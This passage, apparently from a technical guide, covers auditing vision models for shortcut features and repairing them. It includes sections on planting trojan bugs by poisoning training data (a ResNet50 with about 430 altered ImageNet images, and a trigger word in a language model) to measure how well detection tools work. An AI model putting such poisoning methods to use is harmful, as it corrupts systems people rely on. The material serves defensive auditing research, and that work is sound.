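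Written text is easier to test than most features because an auditor can make a control patch that matches it in nearly everything except meaning. The auditor can photograph an object with a label that names something else, with a blank label of the same size, and with a label of meaningless letters. If only the real word changes the network's answer, neither the label itself nor the presence of writing can explain the error.

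For vision-language models, the auditor also needs to decide what counts as a mistake. Reading a label is often part of the task, and a model that answers "What is this product?" from the packaging may be doing what the user wants. The auditor therefore has to make clear that the question is about the object.

### Associations with groups of people

Casper and colleagues (2021) searched for features that made an ImageNet classifier output "bikini", and the generated images showed a particular type of skin. All three types of attack in the paper produced such examples. The team describes the association as a socially harmful bias and notes that feature visualization could also have found it.

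The team showed this association only with generated images and didn't test it with natural ones. Most photographs of bikinis show a lot of skin, so we would expect a classifier to use skin as evidence. Whether the association is harmful depends on whether the network treats people with different skin differently when they wear the same clothes. To find out, an auditor would need to compare how often the network wrongly answers "bikini" for each group, using photographs matched for clothing, pose and setting.

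The evidence is somewhat better for Wang and colleagues' hair-colour classifier, which used skin colour, and for Rane and colleagues' binge-drinking network, which relied partly on sex. If the binge-drinking network had learned to associate binge drinking with men, good overall accuracy could have hidden poor accuracy for women who drink heavily or men who don't.

### False alarms on building sites

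Researchers have begun to use vision-language models to look for hazards in photographs of building sites, but the models tend to report more hazards than experts do. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) tested three explanations for false warnings that an excavator might hit a worker. The model might fail to recognise the worker or the excavator. It might recognise both but not represent how far apart they are. Or it might represent the distance but give more weight to the presence of both in the same picture.

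Zhou tested two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. A program removed all the workers from photographs of sites with excavators, then pasted one worker back in, near the excavator or far from it. After checking the results by hand, Zhou had 355 pairs of pictures. The prompt asked whether the worker was close enough to be in danger, and the model had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

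Qwen labeled 74% of the far scenes hazardous, and InternVL labeled all of them hazardous. Distance made little difference. Even in the quarter of far scenes where the workers were farthest away, Qwen gave a false alarm 66% of the time.

Zhou next tested the scenes with no worker at all, and compared the effects of adding a worker and moving one:

C = m(far) − m(no worker)

R = m(near) − m(far)

Here m is the model's score for "HAZARD" minus its score for "SAFE", so a positive value means an alarm. For Qwen, m averaged −0.79 with no worker. Adding a distant worker raised it by 1.48, to about 0.7, and moving the worker close to the excavator raised it by another 0.62. In Qwen, adding the worker had 2.4 times as much effect as moving the worker closer. In InternVL, it had 3.2 times as much.

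Zhou concludes that having a worker and an excavator in the same scene causes the false alarms. Qwen's results on the edited scenes support this well, but its results on a separate set of unedited photographs differ. The table shows how often Qwen answered "HAZARD".

| Picture | Edited scenes | Unedited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Worker only | not tested | 2% |
| Excavator only | 11% | 34% |
| Both, far apart | 76% | 48% |
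| Both, close together | 85% | 98% |

In the edited scenes, adding a distant worker raised the rate by 65 points, and moving the worker closer added only 9. In the unedited photographs, the corresponding differences were 14 and 50 points, so the worker's position seems to have mattered more than their presence. Zhou still describes Qwen's behaviour on the two sets as the same. The comparison raises the possibility that pasting exaggerated the effect of the worker's presence. It doesn't refute the explanation, because the unedited groups had only 50 photographs each and showed different sites, and the workers in the "far apart" group were unusually distant.

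Only the scenes with a worker contained a pasted object, so editing might explain the difference between them and the scenes without one. Zhou argues that it can't, because both went through the same process. The study lacked a control in which something harmless of the same size, such as a traffic cone, was pasted in the same place. This control matters especially because Qwen, when asked directly, reported a visible worker in only 55% of the far scenes. In at least a fifth of the far scenes, it must have warned of danger to a worker it hadn't reported seeing.

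InternVL fits the explanation less well. It answered "HAZARD" for every edited scene without a worker and for 92% of the unedited photographs that showed only an excavator. Zhou acknowledges that an excavator and a question about danger were enough to produce this answer. Adding a worker raised the score further, but the answer was already "HAZARD".

Zhou also trained a simple probe on the models' activations, which separated near scenes from far ones with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The models' own answers scored only 0.68 and 0.63, so the models seem to have represented distance without fully using it. But on unedited photographs, the probe for Qwen scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Zhou's claim that better spatial perception is unlikely to reduce false alarms therefore rests mainly on the edited scenes.

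Zhou couldn't locate the fault by switching off parts of Qwen. Zhou removed the eight attention heads (components that pass information between parts of the input) whose activity differed most between near and far scenes. This narrowed the gap between near and far scores by about 11% but left the far scores almost unchanged. None of the single neurons tested was responsible either.

One intervention did help. When the probe indicated that the worker was far away, Zhou shifted Qwen's activations in a direction associated with fewer alarms. Qwen then cleared 58% of the far scenes and detected 78% of the near ones. Raising the alarm threshold to give the same detection rate cleared only 36% of the far scenes. This supports the idea that Qwen's activations contained useful information about distance in these scenes, but that it had too little influence on Qwen's answers. The intervention had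 no effect on InternVL's answers.

The false alarms themselves are well established for Qwen. In a further set of 140 unedited photographs, all showing both a worker and an excavator, Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 real violations but also 62 of the 70 safe scenes. A site manager using it would get an alarm for almost every worker near an excavator. A test set whose safe photographs often lacked a worker or an excavator could have hidden this problem.

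### Research classifiers and systems meant for use

The table below lists 13 faults. Eight concern research classifiers, including the COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained for their own study. The other five concern systems meant for use. One of the five involves a network for diagnosing moles, and four involve general-purpose models that anyone can build into a product. One of these models, Grounding DINO, located the workers and excavators in Zhou's photographs.

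Researchers tested these general-purpose models outside any working product and reported the faults after release. No developer in the 13 cases reported catching the fault before releasing a product. Developers have little reason to publish faults that they fix in time, so the published record is a poor guide to how often audits before release succeed.

| Association | Model | Source of the suspicion | Test and effect | Evidence for the cause |
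|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat makes envelope "carton"; child makes tandem "tricycle" | ResNet18, research | SNAFUE | Pasted photographs; no separate rates | Fair for the photographs, weak for biased data |
| Hand and false knife or phone | Grounding DINO, after release | Sparse autoencoder | No causal test; no rate | Weak |
| Water and water ouzel | CLIP, after release | Blocking groups of squares | New backgrounds cut accuracy by 24 points across 33 classes | Fair for backgrounds in general |
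| Black and white birds and killer whales; parallel lines and spatulas; red cars and fiddler crabs | ResNet18, research | SNAFUE | Pasted photographs; no separate rates | Fair for the photographs, weak for merged features |
| Copyright tag and horse | PASCAL VOC classifier, research | Attribution maps | Maps highlight the tag | Good for use of the tag |
| X-ray markings and COVID-19 | Networks trained for the study, research | Explanation methods and generated images | Half of predictive performance lost at other hospitals | Good for some shortcut, weaker for each marking |
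| Ink and melanoma | Network for diagnosing moles | Markings beside benign moles | Significant drop in specificity | Fair |
| Written word and the thing it names | CLIP, after release | Inspection of internal components | Worse than simple classifiers on the same activations | Fair |
| Type of skin and "bikini" | ImageNet classifier, research | Feature-level adversaries | Generated images only | Weak |
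| Worker with excavator and "HAZARD" | Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, after release | Known false alarms | Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's alarms from 11% to 76% | Good for Qwen in edited scenes, weak elsewhere |

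## Measuring what the tools miss, with bugs planted on purpose

The published record shows which faults people have found, but not how many they missed. An auditor whose search turns up nothing has the same problem. How reassuring that is depends on the detection rate d, which is the chance that the search finds a serious fault if the network has one. Let p be the auditor's estimate, before searching, of the chance that there is such a fault. If the search never gives false alarms, the chance of a fault after finding nothing is

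p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 50%. If d is 90%, an empty search lowers the chance of a fault to 9%. If d is 50%, the chance is still 33%. If d is 10%, it is 47%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

It's hard to measure d on ordinary faults because nobody knows how many a network has. Planted bugs avoid this problem because the testers know which bugs are there. Casper and colleagues point out that finding a planted bug also requires correctly predicting how the network will treat new features, which an auditor has to do too.

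### Twelve bugs in a ResNet50

In the 2023 *Red Teaming* paper, Casper and colleagues planted 12 bugs in a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet. They changed a small share of the training pictures or labels, then trained the network for two more passes over the training set. They chose the wrong answer for each bug at random.

| Type of bug | Trigger and wrong answer | Pictures changed or relabelled | Success rate |
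|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley face, "bullfrog"; clownfish, "albatross"; green star on a wallet, "orangutan"; strawberry on a red wolf, "goose" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, "vizsla"; elephant skin, "ice cream"; jellybeans on a piggy bank, "ruler"; wood grain on a ladle, "capuchin" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, "cicada"; apple, "bucket"; sandwich, "cellphone"; donut, "spoonbill" | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

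For a patch bug, the team pasted a small picture into the photograph. They varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't learn to react to a sharp border. For a style bug, they used a program to redraw the whole photograph in the texture of another picture. For a natural feature bug, they used a separate network to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled some of them "cicada" without changing any pixels.

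Half of the patch and style bugs work on any photograph, while the others work only on photographs of one source class, such as wallets. To teach the network that restriction, the team also added the triggers for these class-specific bugs to pictures of other classes without changing their labels.

Only about 430 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, or one in 3,000, had to be changed. Accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 2.9 points, which might make a developer suspicious but wouldn't suggest that forks were the problem.

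The team then tested nine tools for generating or selecting images, including SNAFUE and two versions of feature-level adversaries. They gave each tool the target class and, where relevant, the source class. Each tool produced 100 images per bug, and the team kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. People then chose which of eight pictures or words these ten images most resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

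Each of the nine tools had its own survey of 100 people, and a tenth survey showed another 100 people the images from all nine together. Nobody took more than one survey, so there were 1,000 participants. The team excluded the answers of anyone who failed an attention check.

### What the participants recognised

The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures for each type of bug are averages of the published results for its four bugs.

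| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a pixel search for small triggers | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, inner units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualization, target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
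| Adversarial patch, optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries, one patch at a time | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier method builds the generated image from waves of different frequencies, and the CPPN method uses a small network to compute the colour at each position.

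The best single tool reached 47%, and all nine together reached 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If everyone who didn't recognise a trigger had guessed at random, a score of 49% would mean about 42% of people had recognised it.

No tool reliably revealed the style bugs. TABOR scored 27%, even though its images were essentially noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than like the others. Chance resemblance can also push scores below the 12.5% expected from guessing, as it may have done when people saw all nine tools' images for the style bugs. An auditor should therefore be wary of a multiple-choice score only slightly above chance.

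Results for individual bugs varied widely around the averages. With the trained generator, everyone recognised the sandwich but only 1% recognised the fork. With the version that makes one patch at a time, 98% recognised the fork. For every patch and natural feature bug, at least one tool scored 69% or higher. If an auditor could pick the best tool for each of these eight bugs, the average would be 89%, but people who saw all the images together averaged only 70%. The unhelpful images seem to have distracted them. For the strawberry, the trained generator alone scored 69%, while the combined set scored 35%. An auditor with several tools should probably list the suspects from each one separately before comparing the lists.

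SNAFUE's poor results on patches partly reflect its picture library, although it found only two of the four patches when the team added them.

The team also asked CLIP to answer the survey questions, since human surveys are expensive. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%. It was lowest for the tool that helped people most and highest for Fourier feature visualization of the target class, with which people had done about as well as guessing. An auditor who used CLIP to judge the tools would have picked one of the worst. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need to check them against people first.

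The test was also easier than a real audit. Each tool was given a specific wrong answer to investigate, and each participant knew that one of the eight options was right. An auditor of an ImageNet network has 1,000 possible wrong answers to check and no list of options. In practice, the detection rate could be much lower than 49%, even for bugs like these.

### Testing attribution maps

Attribution maps need a picture that already contains the trigger, so Casper and colleagues inserted the patch triggers into 100 photographs to test 16 attribution methods. They measured how well each map matched the patch's true position by computing the correlation between the two across all pixels. They tested the methods on the ResNet50 and on a VGG19, an older convolutional network.

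The baseline for comparison was an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network. Most of the methods were not clearly better. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in the output, consistently beat the edge detector, though five others did somewhat better than it on average. Occlusion has known weaknesses with very small features, very large ones, and groups of features that act together.

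The measure can score maps a little too low, because the network may have needed only part of the patch, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley face. A patch covered about 8% of the picture, so a map that correctly marked a quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48. The edge detector was scored the same way, so this doesn't explain why some methods failed to beat it.

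Other tests of explanations with planted faults gave similar results. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found that attribution maps could reveal a planted reliance on backgrounds. But people judging whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions and failed to identify defective networks from the maps.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) examines the harder problem auditors face when nobody knows what the cue is. The explanations tested were ineffective when the cue was subtle, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it didn't.

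Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, asked whether visualizations of an abnormally trained network differ from those of normal ones. The methods they tested detected extreme abnormalities but were worse at detecting subtler ones. The methods also often failed to identify which pictures would trigger the abnormal behaviour.

Despite these results, an auditor who already suspects a watermark can use a map to check whether the network gives weight to the corner of the picture where it appears. But a map that shows nothing unusual is weak evidence that the network is sound.

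### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the 49% record on the same network. SaTML is a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Each team submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 bugs, and the organisers showed them to 100 people. The prizes were $4,000 for the best result and another $1,000 for each of four secret bugs, according to the rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page.

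A team led by Jieun Yun set a record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the 2023 paper's trained-generator method. RFLA-Gen2 compares the bugged network's predictions with those of a clean one. Planting the bug may cause the network to confuse the target with classes that resemble the trigger, and the team used these confusions to select the best patches.

FEUD, which came second, optimises a patch that causes the wrong answer, has a CLIP model describe it, and then uses a diffusion model to turn the patch and description into a more realistic picture. For the smiley face, the description was "there is a yellow object with a face in it", and 82% of people chose the right option, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. FEUD did poorly on style bugs, as did most of the other entries.

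TextCAVs, which came third, produces words instead of pictures. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, measure how sensitive class k is to a concept c as follows:

S(c, k) = w_k · h(Ψ(c))

- Ψ(c) is the embedding that a CLIP-type model gives to the text of the concept.
- h is a linear map, trained to convert embeddings from that model into activations in the audited network's penultimate layer.
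- w_k is the list of final-layer weights for class k.

This resembles BEE's score, but h lets the method work on networks that aren't CLIP-type models. The team trains h by comparing the two models' activations on the same images. They also train a second map in the opposite direction, and penalise both maps if converting an embedding there and back changes it. After that, testing a new concept only requires typing it. To automate the search, the competition version ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the bugged network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was.

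Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, came fourth. It optimises pixels directly with few constraints and rewards differences between the images, so that one might show the trigger. Its developers found that a class's ordinary features tended to hide the planted one, much as large ears hide the blue colouring in the elephant example.

The four secret bugs were all triggered by natural features. Entrants could see the wrong answers but not the triggers, and could make one guess per bug.

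| Trigger and wrong answer | Success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, "lawn mower" | 24.2% | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Carrot, "drum" | 32.2% | Right | Right | Basket | Right | Barrel |
| Chair, "coho salmon" | 17.6% | Right | Right | Right | Right | White dog |
| Potted plant, "punching bag" | 40.0% | Right | Right | Right | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

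These results are more impressive than the survey scores because the entrants had no list of options. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs each found all four bugs, including one that worked less than a fifth of the time.

However, both methods, as described, include a comparison with a network that doesn't have the bugs. An auditor looking for an ordinary shortcut rarely has such a network. Another ImageNet network would probably have learned the same link between graffiti and freight cars, so subtracting its results would remove the evidence. The comparison is most useful when an auditor receives a fine-tuned version of a known network and wants to know what the fine-tuning added.

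Some of the wrong guesses may also have been real associations. Boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so SNAFUE may have found a link that the network learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The competition had to count this as a miss, but an auditor would want to test it.

### A shortcut planted by removing the exceptions

Relabelling pictures of forks as cicadas creates a link that no ordinary dataset would contain. Nicolson and colleagues also planted a more realistic shortcut in a network that reads chest X-rays. One of its tasks was to detect atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. Without changing any labels, the team removed every training case in which a patient had atelectasis but no support device, such as a breathing tube or a pacemaker. All the remaining atelectasis patients had a device, so the network could use the device as a cue.

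They trained one ResNet50 on the biased data and another on the standard data. They then used TextCAVs to rank 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their effect on each network's score for atelectasis.

| | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences that mention support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Top 50 sentences that relate to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| AUC for atelectasis, ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

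The difference between 13 and 44 is good evidence that the method responds to this shortcut. The biased network's AUC rose to 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, so testing on similarly biased data would have hidden the shortcut, as at the packing plant.

The 13 sentences for the standard network are harder to interpret, because they could be noise from the method, or the network may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut from the original data. An auditor who had only the standard network would need targeted probes to tell which. The experiment also covers only one planted shortcut, and support devices are easy to detect and radiologists often mention them in reports. A faint scanner artefact that no radiologist mentions would probably be missing from the 5,000 sentences.

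### Are planted bugs too easy to find?

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a planted bug tends to be an unusually strong link between a feature and an answer, so it may be much easier to find than an ordinary fault. If so, a high score on their benchmark would be weak evidence of how a tool performs in a real audit. In their competition report, Casper and colleagues reply that planted bugs offer "a basic sanity check".

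This is a reasonable defence if auditors treat the test as a minimum. Failing it is more informative than passing it, because a tool that misses obvious planted bugs is unlikely to find subtler faults of the same kind, while one that finds the planted bugs may still miss ordinary faults.

The 2023 results also suggest that a strong association can be hard to find. The style bugs worked on nearly every picture, but people almost never recognised them. People recognised the natural feature bugs most often with the best tools, even though those bugs had the lowest success rates. Whether the trigger was an object people could name seems to have mattered more than the strength of the association. The comparison is imperfect because the natural feature questions offered words as options and the others offered pictures.

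Planted bugs can be harder to find than ordinary ones in one respect, because their associations can be harder to guess. A person might guess that a network treats graffiti as evidence of a freight car, but probably not that it treats a fork as evidence of a cicada.

Reese and colleagues offer some evidence that planted and ordinary faults are related. They wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020 to detect deliberately planted bugs. The programme found that networks often develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for example by associating cows with grass, and that attackers could exploit these too. Some of its detection methods also helped find such flaws. These findings support using planted bugs to develop tools, but an auditor can't tell from them how much lower the detection rate is for ordinary faults.

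The programme studied two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights without showing the network any pictures. It is fast and works best on small networks when the tester has other networks for reference, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to the feature that causes it, as TABOR and FEUD do. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger networks.

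Trigger inversion can also give false alarms. *DISTIL* (2025) notes that when a pixel search returns noise instead of the real trigger, testers are more likely to flag a clean network. The 2023 survey couldn't measure false alarms because every question concerned a real bug.

Reese and colleagues also found that a technique that works on images often fails on text and takes a lot of work to adapt. So a detection rate from a 2023 test on a ResNet50 is a poor guide to how the same tool will perform on a current vision-language model. An auditor can get a better estimate by planting bugs in the network they are auditing.

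### Planting bugs in a copy of the network

The packing plant's auditor could start by choosing features that might cause trouble, such as a small sticker on the apple or a yellowish light over the whole picture. The features should be of different kinds, because the 2023 results show that a tool can do well on objects and fail on anything that affects the whole image.

The auditor then plants each feature in a separate copy of the network. For example, the auditor can add stickers to 2,000 of the 5,000 training photographs of bruised apples and to none of the sound ones, then continue training. This creates a spurious correlation without any false labels, as in the X-ray experiment. Adding stickers to some photographs of sound apples weakens the correlation. The stickers' edges need to be blurred, or the network may learn to react to the edges instead of the stickers.

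Before anyone searches for the planted bug, the auditor has to check that the network learned it. If adding a sticker to 200 new photographs of sound apples raises the share that the network labels bruised only from 4% to 6%, the network has barely learned the bug, and the auditor shouldn't count a failure to find it as a miss. The auditor should also check that the network is still accurate on ordinary photographs.

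A colleague who doesn't know what the auditor planted then searches the copies, using the same tools and the same amount of time as in the real audit. Some copies should serve as controls, with the same extra training but no planted feature. Reese and colleagues describe a test that shows why controls matter. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with a planted trigger word, "playfully", and on a clean version. In several layers, text with the trigger shared fewer active features with ordinary text in the bugged model than in the clean one, as they would expect if the autoencoder had learned the bug. But they found the same pattern with "talkative", a word unrelated to the bug, so without that control they could have reported a success.

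The results for the packing plant might look like this, with ten copies for each combination:

| Planted feature | Success rate about 90% | Success rate about 40% | Success rate about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Found in 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Yellowish light | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose the auditor thought there was a 20% chance that the real network had a medium-strength shortcut based on a small mark like the sticker. If the search found none, that chance would fall to about 5% under the formula above. For a medium-strength shortcut based on lighting, the same 20% chance would fall only to 18%. The auditor could then report that the search was fairly good at finding small marks and nearly useless for lighting, and test lighting directly by editing photographs.

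Ten copies give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Even if the colleague finds all ten strong sticker bugs, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. With one or two planted bugs, the auditor would learn whether the tool can work at all, but not how often it fails.

The colleague will probably also report some features that nobody planted. If they report the blue tray in nearly every copy, including the controls, the original network may well have that shortcut, and the auditor should test for it with targeted probes. A reported feature that the probes don't confirm counts as a false alarm.

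## Repair, retesting and the decision to release

Once an auditor has good evidence that an association causes failures, the developer can change the training data, change part of the network, or avoid using the network on images that trigger the fault. These options need different data, and most remove a cue that helped the network on ordinary images.

### New data or a new last layer

The most direct repair is to add training pictures in which the feature and the label disagree, then retrain. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how much balanced data can help. A ResNet50 trained on bird pictures, 95% of which had matching backgrounds, got 73.8% right in its worst group. With backgrounds divided evenly, it got 91.9%. Pictures that break the link can be hard to find, such as melanomas next to a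 plaster. Relabelling takes less work, but it only helps when wrong labels created the link.

Any successful repair may reduce accuracy on pictures like the training data. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. The network scored 99.2% on similar test pictures, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. A developer should expect a large drop in a case like this, because the original accuracy depended on the cues.

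Retraining only the last layer takes much less work. This method, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the rest of the network and fits a new last layer to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. For the packing plant, the groups are the four pairings of label and background. The auditor has to know the label and background of each picture, and should use pictures that the network hasn't trained on.

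DFR assumes that the network has learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found good evidence of this in a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds. It scored only 38.4% in its worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, so it must have learned a lot about birds.

Alavi retrained only the last layer of two networks using edited pictures. One had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped, and it reached 95.7% accuracy in its worst group on bird photographs. The other, a cat and dog network that had started from scratch, reached only 19.0%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They instead trained a classifier on features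 selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Removing a direction from the activations

P-ClArC removes the feature inside the network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. The auditor takes pictures of one class, with and without the feature, and finds the direction in a layer's activations that best tracks it:

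v = cov(a, q) / var(q), scaled to length 1

Here a is the list of activations, and q is 1 if the picture has the feature and 0 otherwise. Using only one class, such as sound apples, helps keep signs of bruising out of the direction. An extra layer then gives every picture the same amount of the feature:

a′ = a − (v · a) v + (v · z) v

where z is the average activation of pictures without the feature. If a picture has 3.0 units of "blue background" and the average grey picture has 0.5, the layer subtracts 2.5 units. The later layers can no longer use this direction to tell blue from grey. Switching off a sparse autoencoder feature, as in the graffiti example, works on a similar principle.

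This needs labels for the feature but little computation. However, the direction may also carry useful information. If bruises and blue backgrounds overlap in the activations, the layer removes some of the evidence of bruising too. It also changes the activations for every class, so removing "water" to fix one class could harm another for which water is a legitimate clue. A related method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction, and can limit the penalty to certain classes.

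### Training on counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing exceptions. A visual counterfactual explainer edits each picture so that the network's prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If an edit turns the belt blue and the network classifies a sound apple as bruised, the teacher keeps the label "sound" and adds the edited picture to the training data. If the edit adds a real bruise, the method discards the edited picture. CFKD needs no background labels and can work even when the original data contain no exceptions, but it requires an image generator and a lot of computation.

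Bender and colleagues reduced the teacher's work by asking for one decision per feature instead of one per picture. Their method raised the classifier's average accuracy across the groups from 96.4% to 97.2% when they used it on the rail tracks shortcut. This removed about a fifth of the errors, but the shortcut had caused few errors on real photographs.

Bad edits can make the network worse. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs with new backgrounds but left a second shortcut, a watermark, in place. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. At the packing plant, training on the edited apples that have brown marks but are still labelled "sound" would teach the network to ignore bruises.

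Edits can also fail to change the cue. On Waterbirds, exact background swaps raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%, but edits from an image generator raised it only to 80.0%. Across the datasets where Alavi could verify the generated edits, only 14–43% of those that passed an automatic check had changed the background. A person should therefore inspect a random sample of the edits for both kinds of error before training starts.

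### Restricting use

A developer who can't repair the network can restrict where it is used. The packing plant could keep its grey belts, or send every picture with a blue background to a person. Neither option needs training data or changes the network's accuracy on the remaining pictures. Sending pictures to a person returns some of the work to people and requires a reliable way to recognise which pictures to send, which is easy for belt colour but much harder for something like a faint scanner artefact.

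### The 2026 reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under difficult conditions. They used five datasets:

- synthetic squares, with background brightness as the cue
- celebrity photographs sorted by smile, with the strength of a watermark as the cue
- celebrity photographs sorted by hair colour, with gender as the cue
- tissue samples from two hospitals, with the colour of the images as the cue
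- ovarian follicles sorted by maturity, with size as the cue

The first four datasets each came in two versions, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. These eight versions had only 1,000 pictures each for training and validation, and each rare group had eight training and two validation pictures. The follicle dataset, the ninth test, was somewhat larger and kept its natural bias. All the networks were ResNet18s trained from scratch.

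The table averages the published results over the nine tests. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels. During training, Group DRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Tests won on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% | 0 |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
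| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 |

CFKD's lead is large, but the comparison favoured it in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a reliable human expert. DFR had to reuse training pictures, and it could learn little from them because the network already classified most of them correctly. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the test isn't independent. DFR does much better with more data and pretrained networks. In Alavi's tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1% to 92.2%.

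Several things didn't work as earlier papers had suggested. SpRAy, a method that groups pictures by their attribution maps, was supposed to supply the group labels but gave no usable ones in four of the nine tests. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the groups by hand. An earlier paper had used SpRAy to find a watermark, but here only 20% of the pictures it assigned to one rare watermark group belonged there. RR-ClArC's results changed sharply with small changes in settings. CFKD brought no improvement on one version of the tissue data, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

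They also had trouble choosing the best version of each repaired network, because two validation pictures give very little information about accuracy on a group. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and each produces a network that classifies 30% of a rare group correctly. If the results are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one network gets both pictures right and so looks perfect on that group, despite misclassifying 70% of it.

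The study reports little about accuracy on ordinary pictures, but its figures for the squares with two rare groups imply that Group DRO lowered it considerably. Before the repair, the network was right on nearly all the common pictures and almost none of the rare ones. Afterwards it was right on about half of the rare ones, but at most 72% of the common ones. Accuracy on pictures like the training data must therefore have fallen from about 98% to no more than 72%.

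### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

All these tests involved one known shortcut at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that mitigating one shortcut can make a network rely more on others. They tested this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a benchmark where both the background and a nearby object are linked to the type of car. They report that the method they propose, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces several shortcuts without this side effect.

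Alavi gives a simple explanation using a linear model, in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer:

margin = evidence from the object + cues that agree with the label − cues that disagree

The network is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose the apple itself contributes 2 units, the background 1.5 and a lamp's reflection 3. For a sound apple on grey with a reflection, the background raises the margin and the reflection lowers it, giving 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. If a repair removes the effect of the background, the margin falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the network is wrong.

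In this example, the reflection has as much influence as before. The network fails because the background no longer cancels part of the reflection's effect. The worst case, a sound apple on blue with a reflection, still improves from −2.5 to −1. The two accounts differ on whether the network relies more on the second cue, but both predict new errors where that cue is misleading.

Alavi saw the same pattern in photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Correcting for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting for both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. On UrbanCars, the Just Train Twice method removed the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds but increased the loss from unusual objects to 16.4 points.

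This is good evidence that the effect occurs when researchers know all the cues. It is less clear how cues interact in real data. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on shortcuts in transformers, describes their combined effect as unknown.

### Retesting

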